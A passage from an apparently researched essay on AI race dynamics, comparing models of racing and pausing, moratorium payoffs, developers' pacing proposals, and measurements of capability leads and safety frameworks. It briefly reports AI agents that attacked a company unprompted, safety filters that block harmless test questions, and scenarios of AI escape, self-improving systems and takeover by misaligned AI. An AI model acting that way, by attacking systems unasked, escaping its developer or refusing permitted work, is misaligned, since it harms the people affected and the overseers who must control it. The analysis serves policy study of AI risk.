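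The setback in the experiment is a *private risk*, because it reduces only the winner's earnings. This can make second place attractive. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Unsafe earn an average of 6.8 units each. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on finishes half a step behind an Unsafe rival and earns an average of 16.6 units, with no risk of a setback. A real company could not protect itself from a global catastrophe by coming second. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, too, a follower can race without adding to the danger, but a disaster ends its profits as well as the leader's.

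Suppose instead that a setback to either player wipes out both players' earnings. Neither study tested this shared version, which is an illustration. The table compares the two versions for players who never change strategy, at a maximum risk of 60%.

| Player's strategy | Rival's strategy | Expected units, private setback | Expected units, shared setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 |
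| Unsafe | Safe | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 27.2 | 10.9 |

Sharing the setback makes an Unsafe rival much more harmful, but it gives a selfish player no new reason to be Safe. Against an Unsafe rival, the payoff from being Unsafe is about five times the payoff from being Safe in both versions, because the rival's risk reduces both payoffs by the same proportion. The loss from a catastrophe cancels out in a similar way in Tan's model.

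When developers copy more successful ones, making a disaster harm both rivals can even encourage risk-taking. Han and colleagues tried a version in which an Unsafe developer's disaster also takes away some or all of its Safe rival's earnings. This makes almost no difference in short races, since a developer that loses the prize has little else to lose. In long races, it removes the advantage of having been careful. With the earlier values for a long race, a developer that starts Safe and then copies its rival has the advantage over an Unsafe one only if the disaster risk is above 50%, rather than 25%.

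People may not be as selfish as the race models assume. Some participants who gambled with their own £2 might have been more careful with someone else's money, and a company's staff might refuse to take a risk that could kill their families. Others might care less about a loss they share with their rival. Repeating the experiment with a shared setback would show which reaction is more common, at least for small stakes.

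## Is the world safer if a cautious developer stays ahead?

If a careful developer pauses, a less careful rival may overtake it and set the industry frontier. Some people therefore argue that careful developers should try to lead, because a developer with a head start can use that time to work on safety without being overtaken.

Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are racing to build the first superintelligence, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

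| What the careful developer does | Risk if it wins | Risk if its rival wins | Its chance of winning | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes slowly with a short lead | 5% | 20% | 40% | 14% |
| Races to stay ahead | 10% | 20% | 80% | 12% |
| Races, and its rival cuts safety in response | 10% | 30% | 65% | 17% |
| Goes slowly with a long lead | 5% | 20% | 80% | 8% |

Racing is safer than going slowly with a short lead only if the rival doesn't respond and is much more careless. If the rival's risk were 12% instead of 20%, the total risk would be 9.2% from going slowly and 10.4% from racing.

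In a series of essays in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, made an influential case for the United States staying ahead in AI. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could "cash in" part of it for extra safety work at the critical moment and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

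The safety regime matters to the argument because a careful winner does not automatically stop anyone else. If the careless developer in the table still builds a system later, with the same 20% risk, the total in the last row rises from 8% to about 23%. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it unclear how Aschenbrenner's regime would come about. He seems to assume that China would not go to war to prevent an American monopoly, and that the US government would want to spend its lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt the second assumption in particular, because the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for alignment.

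They also warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome even if everyone means well. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead with it is then 41%.

### Less time at each level of capability

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses Carlsmith's diagram to argue that racing makes the leader itself less safe. If racing makes a developer advance twice as fast, it replaces each system in half the time, so its researchers have half as long to study that system and use it for safety work. By the time the developer reaches any given capability, it has done less safety research than it would have at the slower speed.

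Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs the newest systems, because results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones and strong systems can do some of the research themselves. They conclude that slowing capability would slow safety research too. This counts against a long halt, but it doesn't answer the argument about speed, because a slower developer gets the same systems later and has longer to work with each one.

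The argument fails if researchers quickly run out of things to learn from each system. Suppose a developer goes through ten levels of capability and gains one point of safety for each month of research. It gains ten points if it spends a month at each level, and five if it spends half a month. But if researchers can gain only 0.4 points at each level before they need a stronger system to learn more, the developer gains four points at either speed.

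In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes this limit used to apply. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the systems of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers current systems a "gold mine" for safety research. If he is right, a month of delay is worth more now than it was in 2023, which partly supports Aschenbrenner's idea of building a lead first and using it up later.

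Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing weakens capability restraint, and that much safety research is far less useful without that restraint. Tests for dangerous capabilities achieve little if the developer can't stop when a system fails them. Methods for containing a misbehaving system work only up to some level of capability, so the developer must be able to stay below it.

This is a strong objection to racing all the way to superintelligence. It is weaker against a developer that plans to race for a while and then stop, since a long lead would make stopping easier, but the lead has to last until then. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and that only level 5 would stop a determined state from stealing their models. A rival could therefore eliminate a lead of many months with one theft.

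A leader's systems might start improving themselves so quickly that a short lead becomes a long one. But such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems.

Technical safety work also addresses only one of the five catastrophes on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list, a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. The others are deliberate misuse, a preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Preventing these takes laws and international agreements, which AI can't speed up much. A careful company that wins the race quickly may therefore leave society unprepared.

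### Would rivals slow down too?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma between two countries, which they think represents the usual case for racing. They then lower the payoff for racing together, because it is so dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone, because winning may not bring lasting dominance. The table shows the payoffs to the country that is choosing.

| | Rival doesn't race | Rival races |
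|---|---|---|
| **Country doesn't race** | 3 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking, under the lowered payoffs, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A country that couldn't influence its rival would therefore race if it had any doubt about what the rival would do.

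Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for holding back depends on the rival being more likely to hold back if the country does. Suppose the rival holds back with probability 70% if the country holds back, and 20% if it races. Holding back then has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and racing has one of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. If the 70% were only 40%, holding back would have an expected payoff of 1.2, and racing would be better. These totals are only illustrative, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of their payoffs to matter.

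They give two reasons to expect a response. A country that races may convince its rival that it must race too, whereas a country that holds back can offer an agreement with inspections and penalties. The country that holds back can also threaten to sabotage its rival's projects, though they warn that this could lead to war.

It is unclear whether China is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. However, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence,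 with more than $53 billion of investment, so a Chinese company might race even if the government doesn't. We can't tell from this evidence how China would respond to an American slowdown.

### When would a front-runner choose a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Two states each choose to race or pause, and the game ends when one of them builds superintelligence. A state that races has a safety level s of 0.85, so its system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if that state wins. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1.

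If both make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability

P = 1 / [1 + exp(−Δ/σ)],

where Δ (delta) is its lead and σ (sigma) measures how much luck matters. This is Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula with σ = 1/m. Racing against a rival that pauses adds 1 − s, or 0.15, to a state's capability.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1. One example is a front-runner with Δ = 0.1, σ = 0.1 and W = 1.

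If its rival pauses, the front-runner wins 73% of the time by pausing too, which is worth 0.731. By racing it wins 92% of the time, which is worth

0.924 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.785 − 0.139C.

Pausing is better if C is above about 0.39.

If its rival races, a front-runner that pauses wins 38% of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.378 − 0.093C, where C is how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good winning is. If it races too, its expected payoff is 0.621 − 0.15C. The front-runner would therefore pause alone only if it thought C was above about 4.3, but it would join a moratorium even if it thought a catastrophe only moderately worse than losing.

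The other state is harder to persuade, because it would probably lose if both paused. With these values, it joins a moratorium only if C is above 2.8. The next table gives the values of C that produce each outcome for different leads, calculated from Roussel and colleagues' formulas.

| Front-runner's lead | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the front-runner pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
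| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

A longer lead also makes pausing alone more useful. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If only the front-runner pauses, the chance is 12% when the two are level, 6% with a lead of 0.2 and 3% with a lead of 0.3.

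A moratorium is also easier to reach when winning matters less or luck matters more. For two states that are level, the lowest C at which both might pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8 if W is 0.7 instead of 1, or if σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1.

However, "pausing" in this model amounts to slow and perfectly safe development, since a state that pauses can still win. If pausing against a racing rival meant certain defeat, the front-runner would do better to race, no matter how bad a catastrophe would be. The rival would create a 15% risk anyway, so C would cancel out, as it does in Tan's model.

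Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because opinion polls, expert statements and new government safety institutes show growing concern about losing control of AI. But people may be more worried because they think a catastrophe is more likely, not because they think it would be worse. In the model, a higher risk from racing also means a greater gain in speed, because both equal 1 − s. Raising the risk from 15% to 30% lowers the C at which evenly matched states could pause together from 1.6 to 0.6, but raises the C at which one would pause alone from 8.9 to 21.

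### Pausing only with a lead

Companies have acted on a version of this argument. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its systems become more capable. The February 2026 version made pausing depend on having a significant lead over competitors.

The condition makes sense for a single careful company, because a pause sets it back less and protects others more when its rivals are far behind. But if every company adopted the same rule, at most one would ever pause. Two equally capable companies would each carry on because of the other, even if both were far past their safety frontiers.

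In his September essay, Amodei looked for a way for companies to slow down together. He was newly worried because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

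He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei acknowledges the second depends on the lead over China. Amodei wants to protect that lead with limits on chip exports and better security against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

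Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies need to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal too. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Other critics suspected that the leading companies were protecting themselves. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which accused the United States of using "regulatory monopolies" to hold back Chinese AI. Alberto also mentions the view that the essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share offering, though he prefers to take Amodei at his word.

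The suspicion has some basis, because a speed limit preserves the leader's advantage. In the earlier example, developer A led B by 8 points, or eight months at full speed. If a rule halves everyone's speed, A stays 8 points ahead and B needs 16 months to reach A's current level. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A limit on capability shrinks the lead, because the leader has to wait at the limit while the others catch up. Someone who wants to slow AI without protecting the largest companies therefore has a reason to prefer a limit on capability to a limit on speed.

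In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with speed limits and embedded evaluators. He also defended Anthropic's wish to lead. He says he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works better when Anthropic is ahead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

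If he is right, a leading company can make its rivals more careful by competing with them for staff. But the evidence is his own account. The practices that spread this way may also be the ones that are easy to adopt. A company might copy a rival's testing methods and still refuse to delay a profitable system for a year.

Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it.

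### How long is the lead, and how long would safety take?

A leading developer can't slow down for longer than its lead without falling behind. Amodei wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers only about six to seven months behind American ones.

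An American slowdown might be able to last longer than six or seven months, because it would also slow Chinese developers, who learn from American systems and methods. ChinaTalk estimates that without this learning they would be 13 to 14 months behind. It concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

If American companies tested finished systems for longer before releasing them, their lead might not shrink, because Chinese developers would have fewer new systems to learn from. But the delay wouldn't slow the growth of capability inside the American companies, so it would protect more against misuse by customers than against a dangerous system escaping from the company that built it.

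The United States could also lengthen its lead by slowing China down. Anthropic argues that stopping chip smuggling and the copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. This would roughly match the year or two that Amodei asks for, without American companies having to go faster. However, China might see these measures as a reason to race.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, which is longer than any plausible lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

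The length of a lead in months is also a poor guide to what the leader can do with it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities count and how a small advantage in AI would turn into military dominance when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If a lead of a few months can't stop a rival from building its own system, it only delays the danger from that system.

A long lead also makes the world safer only to the extent that the leader is more careful than its rivals. In the first table, a long lead reduces the risk from 14% to 8% because the rival's system is four times as dangerous as the leader's. If both systems had a 5% risk, the total would be 5% whoever led, and racing to stay ahead would only add danger. A developer therefore needs good evidence, before racing for the sake of safety, that its rival is much more careless and wouldn't slow down even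 if the developer did. Most developers probably think they are the careful one, so their own opinion is weak evidence.

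## Can real developers be placed on these scales?

Researchers can measure the capability of released AI systems, though often not precisely enough to tell which developer is ahead. Nobody has measured a developer's safety frontier. The nearest substitutes are ratings of companies' safety policies and the capability thresholds that companies say they have crossed.

### One capability score from many tests

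A benchmark, or standard test, doesn't separate the best systems once they all score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks, according to the *Overview* from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The index links the benchmarks through systems that have taken several of them. If the same systems usually do worse on one benchmark than on another, that benchmark is harder, and a good score on it counts for more.

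The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / [1 + exp(−α(C − D))].

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. A system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but α is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A system with a capability of 150 should therefore score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates C, D and α together from the test results, without using release dates or computing power.

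Epoch arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Fudenberg and Koh's model can use these scores because it depends on differences in capability. Jensen and colleagues' formula for the chance of winning is less suitable, because subtracting the same number from both scores changes the result. With scores of 162.5 and 157.3, the formula gives the stronger system a 51% chance, but subtracting 150 from both scores raises it to 63%.

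### Who is ahead, and by how many months?

The table shows each developer's best released system in the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026. The last column gives the distance from the leader in months, based on Epoch's estimate that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024.

| Developer | Best system | ECI | 90% interval | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0 |
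| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 | 6.3 |

The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is much too small to show which was ahead. Even the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 is uncertain. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 90% interval for that gap runs from about 1 to 9 points, or one to eight months. The errors are probably correlated, because the systems took many of the same tests, so the true interval may be narrower.

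The lag also depends on how it is measured. Epoch's trend line passed Kimi K3's score around 10 February, 6.7 months before the date of the data. This lag is longer than the 4.4 months in the table because the best released system was more than two months behind the trend. ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers trail by six to seven months is therefore compatible with these scores.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight system, so anyone can download it. Epoch AI warns that the lag of such systems may be larger than it looks, because there is some evidence that their developers tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. The lag in a particular dangerous ability may also differ from the overall lag. The general index omits many tests of hacking ability, so Epoch calculates a separate index for cybersecurity.

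By November the highest score had risen to 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. This score isn't directly comparable with September's 162.5, because Epoch recalculates the whole index whenever it adds results. GPT-4, for instance, scored 126 in the September data and 122 in November. Globaia also counts 12 times since March 2023 that the record passed from one developer to another, or about once every four months. A leading developer that paused for longer than that would usually have lost first place.

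### Other measures give a different order

METR's *time horizon* measures an AI system's capability by the length of the tasks it can do. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to the system, and estimates the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. A system with a five-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however long the system itself takes.

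A system's measured time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, the longest METR had recorded. At 80%, its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic each released a system on 5 February 2026, and the two measures disagree about which was better.

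| | ECI | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 156.2 | 6 h 30 min | 47 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |

Horizons have been doubling about every 129 days. At that rate, Anthropic was almost four months ahead at 50% success and more than two months ahead at 80%, but about one month behind on the ECI.

The two measures agree about the speed of progress. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that gain takes 130 days. But the time horizon is now less useful for comparing the leading developers, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best systems passed that level in the spring of 2026.

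Popularity with users gives yet another order. The Arena leaderboard rates systems by asking people to choose between their answers. In March 2026, Stanford HAI (2026) reported ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. OpenAI was fourth, although its GPT-5.4 Pro had the highest ECI score of any system at the time. The 22-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is small, since people would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 53% of the time.

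### Scoring rules and test conditions

A system's score also depends on how evaluators treat refusals. Claude Fable 5 has safety filters that sometimes block harmless test questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how an evaluator can count a blocked question as a failure or pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that this fallback happened on about 8% of the tasks in its index.

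Suppose a system would answer 70% of questions correctly without filters, and the filters block 8% of all questions at random. Its score drops to 64.4% if blocked questions count as failures, but only to 69.2% if they go to an older system that answers 60% of them correctly. By Epoch's formula, the drop to 64.4% equals a loss of about 1.2 ECI points on a benchmark like ARC-AGI and 3.2 on one like WeirdML. If every test had the same problem, the system would appear between one and three months less advanced than it is.

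A system's score also depends on how much computing power it may use and on its *harness*, the software and tools that an evaluator gives it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 on Epoch's index, the standard GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, and GPT-5.5 Instant, which answers quickly, scores 143.6. All three have the same version number, but the difference between the first and last is equivalent to more than 15 months of progress. Comparisons between developers should therefore use each developer's strongest configuration, and a developer that tests its own system carelessly may underestimate its capability frontier.

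### Ratings of safety frameworks

Since 2023, AI companies have published *safety frameworks*, which set out how they will identify and limit severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of these for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. The paper's 65 criteria are based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions.

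Anthropic had the highest score, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere had the lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot without inventing new practices. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 framework, which it has since replaced.

Which company ranks first depends on how the four areas are weighted. OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic on finding and analysing risks, but lower on reducing them and on governance. OpenAI would rank first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, instead of 25%, and the other three areas shared the rest equally.

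Other raters disagree more sharply. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but in the AI Lab Watch rating Meta scored only 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also puts Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the written commitments in each framework, while the other two ratings also include factors such as published safety research. Meta made more explicit commitments, and Google DeepMind used more phrases that leave it free to decide later.

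These ratings can't replace a safety frontier. A score of 34% is a share of a checklist, so it can't be subtracted from an ECI score of 162. The score also stays the same when the developer builds a more dangerous system, even though the same precautions may no longer be enough.

A company's actions may also differ from its written promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised in its draft framework. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests. The final version, published a month later, left out these thresholds. A company could also do more than it has written down, so a rating based on documents would be too low.

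The frameworks are weakest on the information most needed to draw a safety frontier. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it accepts, and none published estimates of how likely or severe the harms in its risk models are. Unless a company defines the risk it accepts, the line between safe and unsafe capability isn't fixed, even in principle.

### The thresholds that companies say they have crossed

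Capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards, match the diagram more closely because they are defined by what a system can do. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first system to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, two of its thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons.

These announcements concern different dangers, so they don't show that OpenAI's system is more dangerous than Anthropic's. The definitions collected in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) show that companies set different thresholds even for the same danger. For biological weapons, a system reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Microsoft's High level if it gives similar help to someone with a scientific education,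 and Microsoft's Critical level if it makes a known weapon much easier for a person with little skill to create. The same system could therefore be High at OpenAI and Critical at Microsoft.

The upper levels describe different kinds of capability, so a system might reach either company's threshold without reaching the other's. OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers a system that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole process without people. The CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy covers a system that gives substantial help to a moderately well-funded state programme.

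Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI compares the help its systems give a novice with the help from tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies use a marginal baseline, measuring risk relative to competitors.

A partial common scale is still possible. An independent evaluator could test every company's systems against every company's definitions for one danger. A system that met all the definitions another met, and more, would clearly rank higher. But many pairs of systems would have no clear order, and the evaluator would have to start again for each danger. The results would also show only which safeguards a system needs, while the safety frontier depends on whether those safeguards work.

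Companies also decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its system, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

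The dispute became more serious in November 2026, when METR published a longer investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had not declared this, but its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised to explain within weeks where the company stands against that policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

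### What outsiders can see of internal systems

Epoch's table covers systems that outsiders can test, but a developer's capability frontier includes systems it hasn't released. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic had three such systems, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026.

The unreleased systems changed METR's estimate of the speed of progress. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, on which its systems improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The second rate is 1.9 times the first, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate of this ratio, without the newest internal systems, was about 1.7. If METR includes other developers' systems in the trend, the ratio falls to 1.4.

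A delay between training and release matters more when progress is faster. If a company holds back its newest system for three months, public scores understate the frontier by about 4 points at the old rate of progress and 7 at the new one. This makes it harder to apply Fudenberg and Koh's result that long deployment lags undermine pacing using public scores alone. The 7 points also can't go straight into Epoch's table because, according to notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index relies mostly on private benchmarks and shares few results with the public one.

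Outsiders have been getting better access to AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal systems, including records of the systems' reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In a later investigation, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. It saw internal test scores and data on training compute, and interviewed about 15 staff.

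Most readers can't check the result. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. McCandlish defended this by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a problem for Fudenberg and Koh's suggestion of an evaluator inside each company. An evaluator can reassure rivals about a developer's speed without publishing its methods, but the rivals have to trust the evaluator.

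### Which quantities have been measured?

The table lists the main quantities in the race models and the best evidence for each.

| Quantity | Status | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of released systems | Measured | ECI scores and time horizons |
| Leads between released systems | Measured, with errors of several months | Differences in ECI scores |
| Capability of internal systems | Measured privately | METR's investigations, with redactions |
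| Resources spent on safety | Proxy | One week of data from Anthropic |
| Quality of precautions | Proxy | Ratings of safety frameworks |
| Safety frontier, and how fast it rises | Neither | None |
| Overshoot | Neither | None |
| Hazard rate at a given overshoot | Neither | Expert judgments |
| How much arriving first matters | Neither | Assumed values |

The figure for resources comes from Anthropic, which estimated that 6% of its research and development compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. That is a safety tax of about 6%, if the company's total spending is divided the same way as its compute. Globaia notes that Anthropic counted work that helped both safety and capability as capability work, so the true share may be higher. In Gan's baseline scenario, the labs spend 5% of their total compute on safety and 50% on capability, a tax of 10%. METR had planned to check how Anthropic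 divides its compute, but Anthropic dropped that check.

We cannot estimate overshoot without a safety frontier. The public frontier has been rising by roughly 14 ECI points a year, but nobody knows how fast the safety threshold rises in the same units. If it rose by 7 points a year, developers would have to halve their speed just to stop an overshoot from growing. If safety research raised it by 20 points a year, they could continue at full speed and any existing overshoot would eventually disappear.

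## What is lost when capability and safety are each reduced to one number?

Even perfect measurements of a developer's capability and safety frontiers would leave out much of what determines the risk. Carlsmith lists the main omissions in a footnote. Capability and safety each have many dimensions. Two numbers also don't separate controlling an AI system from getting it to do useful work (*elicitation*), developing a system from deploying it, or being able to act safely from doing so. Disasters vary in probability and severity, and one developer's risks may interact with another's. Several of these omissions can reverse conclusions about, for example, which developer should pause.

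### Two developers and two capabilities

Suppose two developers have the invented scores below. The only danger is hacking, which becomes unsafe above 90 for either of them.

| Developer | Mathematics | Hacking | Average | Hacking score minus 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 80 | 100 | −10 |
| B | 80 | 110 | 95 | 20 |

A has the higher average. If a regulator set a shared threshold of 97 on the average, A would have to pause and B could continue, even though A is 10 points below the danger line and B is 20 points above it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all the danger would also come from A, because A would count as the more capable firm.

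Giving hacking more weight only partly solves the problem. B ranks first once hacking counts for more than 57% of the score. But a regulator worried about another danger would need different weights, and as long as mathematics has any weight, A could cross the threshold just by getting better at mathematics.

Carlsmith accepts that capability has many dimensions but thinks the model extends to them, because the point is "to avoid unsafe regions of capability space". In the example, the unsafe region is everything with a hacking score above 90.

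Staying out of danger still makes sense as an aim after this change, but "ahead" and "gap" become much less clear. One developer is clearly ahead of another only if it is at least as good at everything, so neither A nor B is clearly ahead. The distance between them depends on how many points of mathematics count as much as a point of hacking. How soon A reaches the danger line also depends on what it works on. It gets there in ten months if it improves its hacking by a point a month, and never if it improves only its mathematics. A regulator could therefore limit hacking ability and leave mathematics alone, which it couldn't do with only one number. This fails if training that improves mathematics also improves hacking, but then using one number would lose little.

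Safety can depend on how capabilities combine. Suppose hacking is dangerous only in combination with long-term planning, so that a system is unsafe if it scores above 90 on both. A developer whose system scores 120 for planning and 80 for hacking is safe, and so is one whose system scores 80 for planning and 110 for hacking. If they merge and combine their strengths, the resulting system scores 120 and 110, which is unsafe. A single capability scale cannot represent this, because a merged firm that kept the higher of two safe scores would still be safe.

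Cotton-Barratt also points out that the danger may depend on how far the leading system is ahead. One possible reason, given in Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety*, is that well-behaved AI systems competing in the economy make it harder for a rogue one to gain money and influence. If the other systems are much weaker, they offer less protection. A leader's safety frontier might then fall as its lead grew, which would weaken the case for a careful developer building a long lead. Cotton-Barratt allows that a long lead could also reduce the danger.

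### Harm before release

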